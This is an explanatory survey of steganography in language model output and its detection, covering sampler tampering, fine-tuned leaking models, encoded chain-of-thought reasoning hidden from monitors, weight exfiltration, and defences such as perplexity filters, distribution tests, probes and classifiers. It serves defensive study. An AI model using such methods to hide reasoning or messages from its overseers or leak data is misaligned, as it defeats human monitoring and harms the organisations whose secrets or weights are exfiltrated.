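# Detecting and restricting hidden messages in language model output

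## How text from a language model can carry a hidden message

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, so that only the intended reader suspects it is there. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide its existence. People have hidden messages in text since ancient times. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, are well suited to this because they write fluently and in bulk, with several acceptable wordings available at almost every step. Testing whether a text carries a hidden message is called steganalysis. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) review 148 methods for hiding messages and 60 for detecting them. They observe that most hiding methods that generate their own text carry over to large language models, but most detection methods have not yet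 caught up.

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the standard version of the problem in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters, but he reads every letter first and expects a plot, so they must hide their plans in letters that look innocent to him. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* traces the puzzle to nuclear arms treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted sensors in each other's facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to consider how the other's equipment might secretly transmit the location.

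Simmons later summarised his answer in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. The bits that prove a message genuine can also serve as a covert channel, with one bit of authentication lost for each covert bit. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel can be as hard for a warden as breaking the underlying cipher.

The same thing works with plain words. Suppose the prisoners agreed before their arrest that "begin" means tonight and "start" means wait. One of them writes that his sister's new job will begin in May. An honest letter could contain either word, so the warden learns nothing from rereading the line. A choice between two options carries one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten such choices carry ten bits, enough to pick out one message from 1,024. The hidden message is called the payload, whatever puts it into the text is the encoder, and the person or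 model able to read it is the receiver.

Some wardens alter messages as well as reading them. Anderson tells of an American postal censor in the Second World War who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Paraphrasing a language model's output applies the same method. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, found that paraphrasing could limit the best encoding schemes they built to 3 bits per kilobyte of text under the right conditions. It is a separate defence from those considered here, which leave the wording unchanged.

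### Tokens, probabilities and seeds

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four words, the probabilities for the next word are .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that".

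A separate piece of software, the sampler, uses the model's probabilities to pick one token, usually with a random number. One common method draws a number between 0 and 1 and adds up the probabilities in order until the total exceeds it. If the number is 0.60, the sampler picks "the", because the total is 0.44 after "all" and 0.77 after "the". The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats.

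Operators can adjust how random the choice is with a setting called temperature. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, shows its effect on the four words. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to .59, at 0.1 it reaches .95, and at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, removes chance.

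A generator computes the random numbers from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Anyone who has the model, prompt, settings and seed can therefore rerun the generation and should get the same text. In practice, small differences in hardware and arithmetic sometimes change a token. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measure these changes in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

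The sampler's choice of word is a natural place to hide a message. If the number that selects the word depends on a secret message instead of chance, a receiver with the right information can learn something about the message from the word. An encoder can do this while giving its outputs exactly the same probabilities as ordinary text, which is called distribution-preserving encoding.

### Measuring the room for a payload

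Most of the arguments about detection rest on five quantities.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a reference model gives the token, and its unit is the bit. In the example, "all" has a surprisal of 1.2 bits and "that" has 3.6. A text's perplexity is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal per token. An average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, the same as if each token had been one of eight equally likely tokens.

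Entropy is the average surisal of a distribution's own samples, and it limits how many bits those samples can carry. The four-word distribution has an entropy of about 1.75 bits. This falls to 1.36 bits at temperature 0.5 and 0.29 at 0.1, so lowering the temperature leaves an encoder less room for a message. Greedy decoding leaves no room, at least for an encoder that relies on the random choice of words.

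The rate is the number of payload bits per token, so a 256-token answer that hides 32 bits has a rate of 0.125. Rates depend heavily on whether the message has to survive editing. Rinberg and colleagues note that schemes which assume nobody edits the text can embed almost as many bits as its entropy allows. Watermarks, which providers add so that they can later identify machine-written text, have to survive editing. Even the highest-throughput designs embed about one bit per block of text, and each block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy.

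The last quantity is KL divergence, also called relative entropy. It measures how far a distribution departs from the cover distribution, which is the probability distribution of the texts that would appear if nothing were hidden. It is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose an honest writer picks "begin" 75% of the time and "start" 25%, while an encoder sending random bits uses each word half the time. The encoder's distribution then diverges from the honest one by 0.19 bits per choice. The warden can learn almost nothing from one letter, but over hundreds of letters the excess of "start" becomes hard to miss. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) made this divergence the measure of security. A smaller divergence puts a tighter limit on how well any test of the text can detect a hidden message.

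Cachin warned that his model depends on having the right cover distribution. A stream of random bits, for example, can hide an encrypted message perfectly, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

### Three kinds of encoder

Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who controls the server and tampers with the sampler, changing how it picks tokens but leaving the model as it is. In their scenario, the attacker steals the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, by hiding them in its output. Providers send out hundreds of gigabytes of text a day, which gives the attacker plenty of text to hide them in. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, add a variant in which the attacker sits outside the server, intercepts the output and uses a copy of the model to encode the hidden message.

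A model can also be fine-tuned to leak information through hidden messages. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, which in this case contain hidden messages. It changes the model's probabilities so that its ordinary output carries the message, with no change to the sampler. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, fine-tuned six models, ranging from 30 billion to 975 billion parameters, on answers into which a program had inserted encoded numbers.

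A model can also hide content without anyone tampering with it or training it to do so. This may result from a prompt, or from habits that training accidentally rewarded. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which hidden messages arose when researchers trained models against an overseer. If a monitor (a language model that reads the output) penalises some kind of content during training, outputs that convey the same content unnoticed escape the penalty, and training reinforces them.

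The last two kinds differ in who wanted the leak, which can be unclear. Both are clearly distinct from the tampered sampler, and the distinction matters in practice. Rinberg and colleagues say in a footnote that their scheme offers no defence when a model is intended to reveal its weights, because the server has then done what it should.

### Messages to others and reasoning for later use

The receiver of a hidden message can also be the model that wrote it. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it to check what the model is doing. Roger and Greenblatt use the term "encoded reasoning" for intermediate steps written in a form that human readers cannot understand, and they showed that models can learn through training to use it to perform better.

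Anwar and colleagues treat "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning as the same thing, but Schulz and colleagues distinguish them. In their usage, encoded reasoning is illegible and undisguised, whereas steganographic reasoning looks like sensible work on some other topic. The distinction is useful for a defender because gibberish is easy to notice. It also affects how worried to be, because Schulz and colleagues found steganographic reasoning far harder for models to learn than simple hidden messaging, and report that nobody has yet observed it in a production model.

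A model that hides reasoning for its own later use avoids some of the prisoners' difficulties. It is both sender and receiver, so it doesn't need to find an accomplice or arrange outside delivery. But it must read the hidden calculation back and continue it step by step, whereas a message only has to arrive. Schulz and colleagues use this to check whether a hidden trace is genuine, by corrupting one value in it and seeing whether the error carries through to later steps.

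The defender's bigger problem is finding the cover distribution. When the model is known and the sampler is honest, the model's own probabilities provide it. For chains of thought, Anwar and colleagues argue that the search is circular, because collecting a sample of harmless reasoning requires already being able to tell which reasoning is harmless. Normal reasoning also varies a good deal between models, so a sample from one may be a poor guide to another.

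### What the defender can see

How much a defender can do depends on what evidence they can access. Someone who receives text from an outside system has only the text, while the company that runs the model can have nearly all the evidence if it chooses to keep it. Each row below covers one kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What the defender can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Read it with another model, or compute surprisal under a substitute model | The substitute's probabilities differ from those of the model that wrote the text |
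| The model's probabilities | Compare the chosen tokens, over many texts, with what honest sampling gives | A fine-tuned model's probabilities already include the leak, so the defender needs an earlier copy for comparison |
| The seed, together with the model | Generate the text again and compare it token by token | A model that leaks by its own habits produces the same leak again |
| Internal activations | Search the numbers inside the network for signs of hidden content | A tampered sampler acts after the network has computed its probabilities |
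| The receiver's behaviour | Check whether the text helps the receiver more than it should | The defender must observe the receiver on a task where the help shows |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes on its way to the probabilities. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to recognise patterns in these numbers. Probes are not limited to what appears in the text, but Dimgba and Williams cite recent work by Westphal and colleagues in which models adapted to escape them.

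The least obvious evidence of a hidden message is the receiver's behaviour. Anwar and colleagues argue that people and programs hide messages to get something done, so the message should eventually affect what the receiver does. In their example, a piece of reasoning contains hidden hints for passing difficult software tests. A model that can decode the hints passes far more often than a trusted model of similar ability, which the defender believes is not cooperating with the encoder. This difference can appear even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text. Measuring it requires a comparable trusted model, which may be hard to find for the strongest systems.

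### Detecting, reading and limiting

A defender may want to detect a payload, read it, or keep it small. Achieving one of these aims does not always achieve the others. Cachin treats detection as deciding whether a text came from the cover distribution or from an encoder. Reading the payload is usually harder. Both Cachin and Anderson assume that the defender knows the whole method except for a secret key, and without that key, a defender who correctly detects a payload may still have no idea what it contains.

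Limiting how much hidden information a model's output can carry requires neither detecting a message nor having the key to it. The weights of a one-terabyte model amount to 8 trillion bits, so at one hidden bit per token a thief needs 8 trillion tokens, and halving the rate doubles that number. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a leak stretched over months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. But an escape signal takes only one bit, and no plausible cap on volume would stop it. Detection is also limited at low rates. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) concludes that outside monitoring works above a certain covert rate but cannot certify that slower channels are absent. An auditor can still use that threshold as an upper bound on the rate at which information could have leaked undetected.

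A detector, which is any procedure that flags suspicious texts, can miss payloads or flag clean texts. The false-positive rate is the share of clean texts it flags. Even a low rate can make most flags false when payloads are rare. If 100 of a million responses carry payloads, a detector that catches all 100 with a false-positive rate of 1% also flags about 10,000 clean responses, so only about one in a hundred flagged responses carries a payload.

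Dimgba and Williams tested defenses against messages hidden in 104 responses through the choice of synonyms. Rewriting every response prevented full recovery of 103 messages. Rewriting only the responses flagged by a detector, which was set to limit false alarms, prevented full recovery of just one. A more sensitive setting gave better protection but altered 35 of 104 clean responses. The rewriting worked well in all of these runs, but the detector limited the protection. They also measured recovery in more than one way, because a receiver who gets some of the bits right may still have nothing useful, since random guessing gets half of them right.

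These figures come from fixed encoders, and a defence that has faced only these has not been seriously tested. Dimgba and Williams also ran a small trial, with 48 responses over four rounds, of an adaptive encoder, which knows which defence is in use and adjusts to it. After each message, the attacker learned whether the detector had flagged it, what the defence had done to it and whether it had arrived intact, but it used only the last of these to decide whether to keep its hiding method or switch to another. Switching recovered more bits, although the gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The attacker was also weak, because it could only choose methods from a fixed list and never saw the detector's scores.

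## Perplexity filters and tests for a shifted distribution

The simplest automatic detector is a perplexity filter, which needs only the text and a language model to score it. Text built to carry arbitrary data tends to contain odd word choices, which a language model gives a low probability. The filter works in four steps.

1. The defender chooses a reference model, either the model that wrote the text or a smaller one that costs less to run.
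2. The reference model goes through the text and gives each token a surprisal.
3. The filter averages the surprisals, or computes the perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order.
4. The defender scores a large sample of ordinary traffic in the same way and sets a threshold that few of those texts exceed, perhaps 1% of them. The filter then blocks or flags any text above the threshold.

A perplexity filter easily detects raw data. Encrypted data written as random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 averages at least 17 bits of surprisal per token under any reference model, while fluent prose averages a few bits.

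Researchers have used perplexity to look for hidden messages since at least 2008, when Meng and colleagues published a paper on the idea. The test suited the encoders of the time. *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding* (2018) found that perplexity rose as the text carried more hidden bits, for nearly every method it tried. The test needs a trained reference model, though. In *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* (2021), a network with random weights gave ordinary and message-carrying texts indistinguishable perplexities, and a difference appeared only after training.

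In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Adam Karvonen proposed a perplexity filter to guard against the theft of model weights. A small language model would score everything leaving a data centre, offline if necessary so that users would not have to wait. If GPT-4's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief who can get 1 gigabyte a day past the filter needs 2,000 days to steal them. At 100 megabytes a day, the theft takes 20,000 days. The operator could therefore let through 100 megabytes of flagged text a day, and so tolerate many false alarms.

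One commenter replied that the filter would not work, because an attacker who controls the sampler can encode any bits in the entropy of natural language. The commenter also thought filtering was strictly worse than compression, because the operator can compress text predictable enough to pass the filter and cap the compressed size, which is a hard physical limit. Others answered that a filter still reduces the hidden bits per token and helps when the attacker controls some machines but not the point where traffic leaves the building. Karvonen later worked with Rinberg and colleagues on a check that uses the sampling seed instead.

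### How quickly a small bias shows

Suppose that two tokens are possible at every position, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. An encoder that hides one random bit per token by choosing between them uses each equally often. The KL divergence of its output from ordinary model output is ½ log₂(0.5/0.6) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.029 bits per token.

The likelier word has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and the other 1.32. Honest text therefore averages 0.97 bits per token and the encoder's text 1.03, an excess of about 0.06. A single token provides almost no evidence, since the surprisal of honest tokens has a standard deviation of 0.29 bits. But over n tokens the total excess grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of n. After 100 tokens the excess is 5.8 bits and the standard deviation 2.9, so the excess is about 2 standard deviations.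 After 1,000 tokens the excess is 58 bits and the standard deviation 9, or about 6.5 standard deviations. At that length, a threshold 3 standard deviations above the honest average flags roughly one honest text in 740 and misses fewer than one encoded text in 2,000.

The encoder can respond by hiding bits at only some positions and sampling honestly at the rest. It can use about 490 positions in 10,000 tokens while keeping its excess within one standard deviation. In a million tokens it can use about 4,900, so a hundred times as much text allows only ten times the payload.

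Steganographers call this pattern the square root law. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) states it for digital images, where nobody knows the cover distribution perfectly, so every practical encoder leaves some divergence from it. A sender whose payload grows faster than the square root of the number of images sent will almost certainly be detected in the long run. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises caution about the law, because other models of the problem let the payload grow in direct proportion to the traffic. The two papers disagree about which encoders are realistic.

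For language models, the answer depends on who encodes the message. An attacker inside the server has the exact probabilities and can, in principle, leave no divergence. Yan and colleagues compare encoding methods and mark two from 2021, ADG and Meteor, as changing the distribution and a later one, Discop, as preserving it, so the law constrains only the first two.

### Why differences between topics hide the shift

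The calculation above assumes that the defender knows the token probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. A defender with the exact model, prompt and settings can compute these probabilities, then subtract the entropy of each token's distribution from the token's surprisal. These differences average zero under ordinary sampling, whatever the text is about, so the encoder's average excess of 0.06 bits per token becomes detectable after enough tokens.

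A defender with only a substitute model, or without the prompt, can't make this correction accurately. Boilerplate code then scores low and a poem or a list of surnames scores high, whether or not they carry a payload. Suppose that topic alone makes the average surprisal of answers without a payload vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits per token. The encoder's excess is a fifth of that. Longer answers don't help, because topic shifts the average for a long answer as much as for a short one. The excess is a fifth of a standard deviation at 100 tokens and much the same at 10,000.

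Pooling many answers makes the excess easier to detect. With about 240 answers, the excess reaches 3 standard deviations of the pooled average, provided that the mix of topics stays the same, which it rarely does. If poems score 2 bits per token above everything else, a rise of three percentage points in the share of poems raises the average by 0.06 bits, as much as the encoder would. A defender can remove some of this variation by sorting traffic by topic first, but then has less text to test in each group.

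### Text that scores too low, or exactly right

A filter that looks only for high surprisal misses encoders that use only common words. In the earlier four-word example, an encoder that picks "all" (.44) and "the" (.33) equally often, and no other words, hides one bit per token. Its text averages 1.39 bits of surprisal per token, while honest sampling averages 1.75, so the encoder's text looks more natural to the filter than honest text does.

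A second threshold at the low end deals with this case. High perplexity can also mislead. *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2024) reports that packing in more bits raised perplexity but brought the text's statistics closer to those of natural writing, and that such text could be harder for machines to detect even as it became more chaotic to read.

An encoder can also match the average surprisal of honest text exactly, so that no threshold on the average can detect it. Suppose four words have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and honest text averages 1.75 bits per token. An encoder that uses the first word a quarter of the time and the second three quarters of the time also averages 1.75, while carrying up to 0.81 bits of hidden message per token.

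The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects the difference easily because it compares whole distributions. For every possible value, it computes the share of each sample at or below that value, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. Here, half of the honest tokens have a surprisal of 1 bit, but only a quarter of the encoder's do. A few dozen tokens are enough to establish this gap of 0.25. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the test to psycholinguistic features of text to detect whether a provider has modified its model.

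Finding a modified model and finding a biased encoder are nearly the same statistical problem. Dai and Cai pointed out in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (2019) that an encoder that draws words in a non-standard way in effect creates a new language model. They measured its distance from the original by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of texts. This distance determines how well the best detector can do. In the 0.6/0.4 example, it is 0.1 for a single token, so if the encoder and the original model are equally likely sources, the best possible guess about which one produced the token is right 55% of the time.

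Most of the recent tests come from people auditing commercial APIs to check whether they serve the advertised model. Three of these tests show what auditors can detect with different kinds of access.

The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) needs only text. The researchers collect answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, then compare them in pairs by counting the positions where their characters or tokens differ. If answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources, the two distributions differ.

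*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a test that also needs the probabilities of a reference model. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the API and, typically, 100 from the reference model, then ranks them all by score and records the position of the API's answer. If both sources are the same model, every position is equally likely, so over many prompts the positions should be evenly spread. Clustering at any position is evidence that the sources differ. Of five possible scores, log-rank separated models best. It is the logarithm of a token's place in the reference model's list of tokens from most to least likely.

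*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests a single token many times and compares the probabilities that two APIs report for it. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test pools both sets of results, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups, and checks how often these groups differ as much as the original ones. The test is cheap and can detect a change to the weights. It would probably miss a tampered sampler, because tampering with the sampler need not change the reported probabilities.

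*DiFR* (2025) contrasts the first two tests with checks that use the sampling seed. The tests show only that outputs are consistent with a distribution, and a distribution-preserving encoder produces consistent outputs by design.

### What a threshold can guarantee

A filter can limit the size of a hidden payload without detecting it. If the filter blocks every n-token text whose average surprisal exceeds t bits per token, any text that passes has a total surprisal of at most nt bits.

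The total surprisal of a text is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the reference model gives it. A text of n tokens that passes therefore has a probability of at least 2^(−nt). The probabilities of all n-token texts add up to 1, so at most 2^(nt) of them can pass. A receiver needs a different text for each of the 2^k possible k-bit payloads, so k is at most nt and the rate is at most t bits per token.

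The bound holds for any encoder, even one that uses a secret key and was designed with full knowledge of the filter. It also holds for any reference model, although the defender must set t higher if the model is bad. Without the filter, a thief could send 17 bits per token by sending random tokens. With t at 3 bits, the thief needs nearly six times as many tokens to send the same data. For the one-terabyte model in the earlier example, the minimum rises from about 0.5 trillion tokens to 2.7 trillion.

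The same limit applies to averages. If texts carry r random payload bits per token, their average surprisal per token is at least r bits under a reference that can't predict the payload. This average equals the entropy of the encoder's texts plus their divergence from the reference. In the 0.6/0.4 example, one bit of payload plus 0.03 bits of divergence gives an average surprisal of 1.03 bits.

The defender has to set t high enough for honest text to pass. The average surprisal of honest text is its entropy plus a penalty for any mismatch between the reference model and the model that wrote it. Suppose the entropy is 2 bits per token, a small reference model adds 0.5, and the defender allows another 0.5 for unusual topics, which puts t at 3. An encoder that imitates honest text perfectly can then carry close to 2 bits per token without looking suspicious. An adaptive encoder can try to carry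 more by picking less likely words, but never more than 3 bits per token.

A better reference model and separate thresholds for different topics can shrink the margin above 2 bits, but they can't remove the 2 bits themselves without blocking honest answers. Karvonen's critic was therefore right that an attacker can still use the entropy of language, though the filter does cap the rate, as his defenders said.

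### Models fine-tuned to leak

A defender may have no clean version of a fine-tuned model to compare against. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an adversary trains a model to leak secrets and publishes it on a platform such as Hugging Face as a tool for writing emails or summaries. A company downloads the model and uses it on confidential documents. The adversary then recovers secrets from the text the company sends out or publishes, without needing access to the company's systems.

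In the main scheme, the model learns to treat its vocabulary as two groups of tokens and to choose each token from the group that stands for the next bit of the secret. Llama 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, conveyed new 32-bit secrets without error 87% of the time on prompts from its training and 56% of the time on unfamiliar prompts. On the unfamiliar prompts it still got 97% of individual bits right, but a secret counted as error-free only if all 32 bits were correct.

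The paper's abstract says that these models can evade human detection, a stronger claim than its results support. Three annotators knew, as real users would not, that some texts came from compromised models. When they judged texts one at a time, their majority vote was correct about 80% of the time. When they saw a clean and a compromised text side by side, they correctly told them apart in 91% of pairs for Llama and 86% for Ministral, a similar model from Mistral AI. The compromised texts were recognizable by odd spellings and capital letters, which appeared because the natural token sometimes belonged to the wrong group. Meier and colleagues concentrated on human readers because automated steganalysis of model output was not yet standard practice.

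Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) argue in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* that fine-tuning for any purpose changes a model's probabilities, so a difference from the original model's distribution is not evidence of a leak. They trained Llama and Ministral models to hide one bit per token and measured the perplexity of their texts under the original model, as a filter would. Perplexity and KL divergence both rose, but they judged the increases to be within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning. Only the Ministral models with all their weights retrained wrote noticeably less coherent text.

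They also argue that much larger payloads could hide within the same range, and support this with two theorems about greedy decoding. If the vocabulary is divided into n groups, choosing a group conveys log₂ n bits. To signal a given group, the fine-tuned model only has to make some token from that group its top choice.

Theorem 7.1 gives the smallest KL divergence needed to make the required token tie for most likely. To reach this minimum, the model lowers the likelier tokens and raises the required one until they tie, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the paper's example, the top token has probability 0.5 and the required token 0.3. Both end up at about 0.40, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.04 bits. With 1,024 groups, the model would send 10 bits per token by making this small change.

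But the example can't hold for most of the groups. At most three tokens can have a probability of 0.3 or more, so even the most likely token in nearly all of the 1,024 groups must have a very low probability, and a random payload selects each group equally often. If the 0.5 and the 0.3 stay the same and the remaining 0.2 is spread evenly over one token in each of the other 1,022 groups, the theorem's formula gives an average penalty of about 1.8 bits per token, nearly fifty times the figure in the example.

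The theorem also measures the wrong thing for a defender who reads the output. It compares the models' next-token probabilities, but greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, however narrow its lead. A token to which the original model gave a very low probability therefore appears every time the payload requires it. With the probabilities just described, the output would average about 12 bits of surprisal per token. The counting argument shows that no arrangement can average below 10 bits, a perplexity of 1,024, and any reasonable filter would catch text at that level.

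Theorem 7.2 has the same problem. It puts the minimum perplexity at 2^((n−1)/n), which approaches 2 as n grows, however many bits each token carries. The proof uses the fine-tuned model's probabilities to score the token the original model would have preferred, not the token the fine-tuned model emitted. Perplexity computed this way can be low even when the original model assigns the text a very low probability.

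Ordinary sampling would also defeat the attacker's minimal change, since a token tied at 0.40 appears only 40% of the time. But raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 barely changed the share of correct bits in nearly all the models that Westphal and colleagues trained. They attribute this to training that moves probability onto the whole group of correct tokens rather than a single one. This shift is much larger than the theoretical minimum.

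So the theorems give no reason to think that 10 bits per token could get past a perplexity filter. The experiments at one bit per token are better evidence, and they support the paper's main point. That rate is well below the entropy of ordinary prose, and the shift in distribution is hard to distinguish from the side effects of harmless training.

### Looking inside the model

Westphal and colleagues propose testing the model's activations instead, using linear probes, which compute only a weighted sum of the activations. The defender plants known secrets in prompts, records the activations while the model answers, and trains probes to recover the secrets. If the probes recover much more from the fine-tuned model than from the original, the fine-tuned model is probably processing the secret to send it.

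They used 1,000 four-letter secrets, 800 for training the probes and 200 for testing, and prompts unlike those from the fine-tuning. One set of probes predicted the individual payload bits. At the last layer, these were right 95–100% of the time for most of the fine-tuned models and about 60% for the originals, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is of limited use because training such probes requires knowing how the scheme turns secrets into bits and tokens into groups, and a defender who knows that can read the payload directly from the text.

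The other set of probes is of more practical interest because it can be used without knowing the scheme. These probes predict the secret's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its letters in the model. They too recovered more from the fine-tuned models than from the originals, though by a smaller margin.

The models in these first tests were trained only to leak, which reduced their general abilities by more than 30 percentage points on average in the worst group. Because a real attacker would want a model that people keep using, Westphal and colleagues then mixed in 25% ordinary training examples, which restored much of the lost ability and left the hidden channel working. The probes' bit accuracy stayed at 96% or above in 15 of 16 configurations, and their recovery of the embedding was better than for the original model in all 16.

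The probes failed in other cases. Bit probes did not show the usual sharp separation when the scheme used embeddings both to encode the letters and to group the tokens, and results for the fully retrained Ministral models were less clear. The hardest test was a control that scrambled the payload with a mask derived from the secret, so that nobody could decode the secret from the text. Bit probes then detected the fine-tuning in only three of eight cases. Embedding probes did better but failed on a fully retrained Ministral model, which scored 0.22 compared with 0.25 for the original model, on a scale where 1 is perfect recovery.

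The set-up also favours the defender because the planted secrets appeared in the format that the models had learned to respond to, such as the word "secret" followed by four letters. In practice, a defender who doesn't know the trigger might plant secrets that the model doesn't respond to. The baseline was the original model rather than a harmless fine-tune of it, so the experiments didn't measure how often the probes would flag a harmless model that pays close attention to its prompt.

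Westphal and colleagues concede that an attacker might design training to evade linear probes. Their method also requires access to hidden states, which a company has when it runs an open model on its own machines but not when it uses a model through someone else's API. They describe detection from outputs alone as an open problem.

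## Classifiers trained to recognise hidden messages

Perplexity filters and distribution tests measure a quantity chosen in advance. A trained classifier instead learns from examples which features of a text matter, and it needs no access to the model that wrote the text. The defender collects and labels clean texts and texts that carry payloads, then typically trains the classifier on three fifths of them. During training, the classifier scores each text, and a program adjusts the classifier's weights to move the score towards the correct label. The defender uses another fifth of the texts to choose settings and keeps the last fifth for the final test, because a large classifier can memorise its training texts.

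Researchers usually test a classifier on equal numbers of texts with and without a payload, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Many papers instead report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that carry a payload) with recall (the share of payload-carrying texts that the classifier flags). Random guessing gives an F1 of about 50%, and flagging every text gives 67%. An F1 in the sixties may therefore be very little evidence that a classifier can detect payloads.

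### From hand-made features to large language models

The earliest classifiers used hand-designed statistical features, mostly to catch encoders that swapped words for synonyms. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states that these classifiers became less effective as language models improved.

From 2019, classifiers used neural networks that learned features on their own. FCN used a single layer of connections to find correlations between words. TS-RNN used a recurrent network, which goes through a text word by word and keeps a running summary of what came before. It was based on the idea that hiding bits distorts the probability of each word given its context. A year later, TS-CSW used a convolutional network, which slides windows of several widths along the text to pick up unusual short phrases.

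These networks started with little knowledge of language. In 2021, *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* used a trained language model to strengthen recurrent detectors. Other researchers began building on BERT, a network already trained on a large body of text to predict missing words. Yan and colleagues describe how BERT-based detectors gradually came to dominate the field.

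Bai and colleagues used larger models, fine-tuning Llama and Bloomz, each with about 7 billion parameters, to answer in words whether a text contained a hidden message. They trained only a small add-on (4.2 million parameters for Llama), which needed only one consumer graphics card. The clean texts were human-written tweets, film reviews and news sentences. The texts with hidden messages came from copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, that the researchers had trained on the same three kinds of material.

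Without fine-tuning, both models did little better than chance. With it, Llama classified 89–91% of the film-review texts correctly, depending on the encoder, compared with 73–82% for the best older detectors. On tweets, which averaged about ten tokens, Llama's accuracy was only 78–82%. The genuine tweets that the classifiers wrongly flagged included one that read "Yay". Across the experiments, accuracy was below 80% for texts under 10 tokens, at least 90% for texts over 20 and 100% for texts over 70.

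Few detectors have followed this route. Of the 60 detection methods in their survey of August 2026, Yan and colleagues list five as adaptable to large language models, meaning that a large model can do the classifying:

- One fine-tunes open models, as Bai and colleagues did.
- Another gives ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples in a prompt, with no training.
- A third can either generate a verdict or work as a conventional classifier.
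- The fourth adds a database of commonsense facts to catch logical slips in social media posts.
- The most recent, from 2026, extracts several kinds of features from the text.

The test material has changed even less. Forty-six of the 60 methods use a collection of tweets from 2009, 43 use film reviews published in 2011, and 31 use a news collection from 2017. Yan and colleagues note that these are still the only widely adopted benchmarks, and that papers on hiding messages differ in their datasets, models and detectors. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

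### Scores against recent encoders

The choice of clean text, meaning text without hidden messages, matters at least as much as the choice of classifier. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (Pang and Bai, 2025) used ordinary answers from the same chat model that wrote the answers containing hidden messages. *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity* (Pang, 2024) used human writing. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Xiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) tested one method that leaves a human text unchanged and two that generate new text.

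The table gives ranges across three chat models for Pang and Bai, and across three classifiers for the other two papers. Pang's rows are for Llama 2.

| Study | Encoder | Rate | Text length | Clean text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and Bai | Meteor | 0.40–1.30 bits per token | Up to 500 tokens | Same model, no payload | F1 52–54% |
| Pang and Bai | Discop | 0.33–0.84 bits per token | Up to 500 tokens | Same model, no payload | F1 50–52% |
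| Pang and Bai | SparSamp | 0.57–1.89 bits per token | Up to 500 tokens | Same model, no payload | F1 51–52% |
| Pang and Bai | iMEC | 0.61–1.62 bits per token | Up to 500 tokens | Same model, no payload | F1 52–55% |
| Xiang and colleagues | ADG | 5.2 bits per word | Generated text | Described only as cover texts | Accuracy 52–56% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Discop | 5.5 bits per word | Generated text | Described only as cover texts | Accuracy 50–51% |
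| Xiang and colleagues | CLstega | 0.42 bits per word | Sentences of 10 words or more | Unaltered human sentences | Accuracy 50% |
| Pang | Discop | 0.25 bits per token | Film reviews | Human film reviews | F1 81–84% |
| Pang | None (ordinary sampling) | 0 | Film reviews | Human film reviews | F1 84–85% |

Discop and SparSamp preserve the model's distribution, so any classifier should score close to 50% when the clean text comes from the same model, and TS-CSW did. ADG changes the distribution slightly, and the classifiers used by Xiang and colleagues did a little better against it. The best reached 56%.

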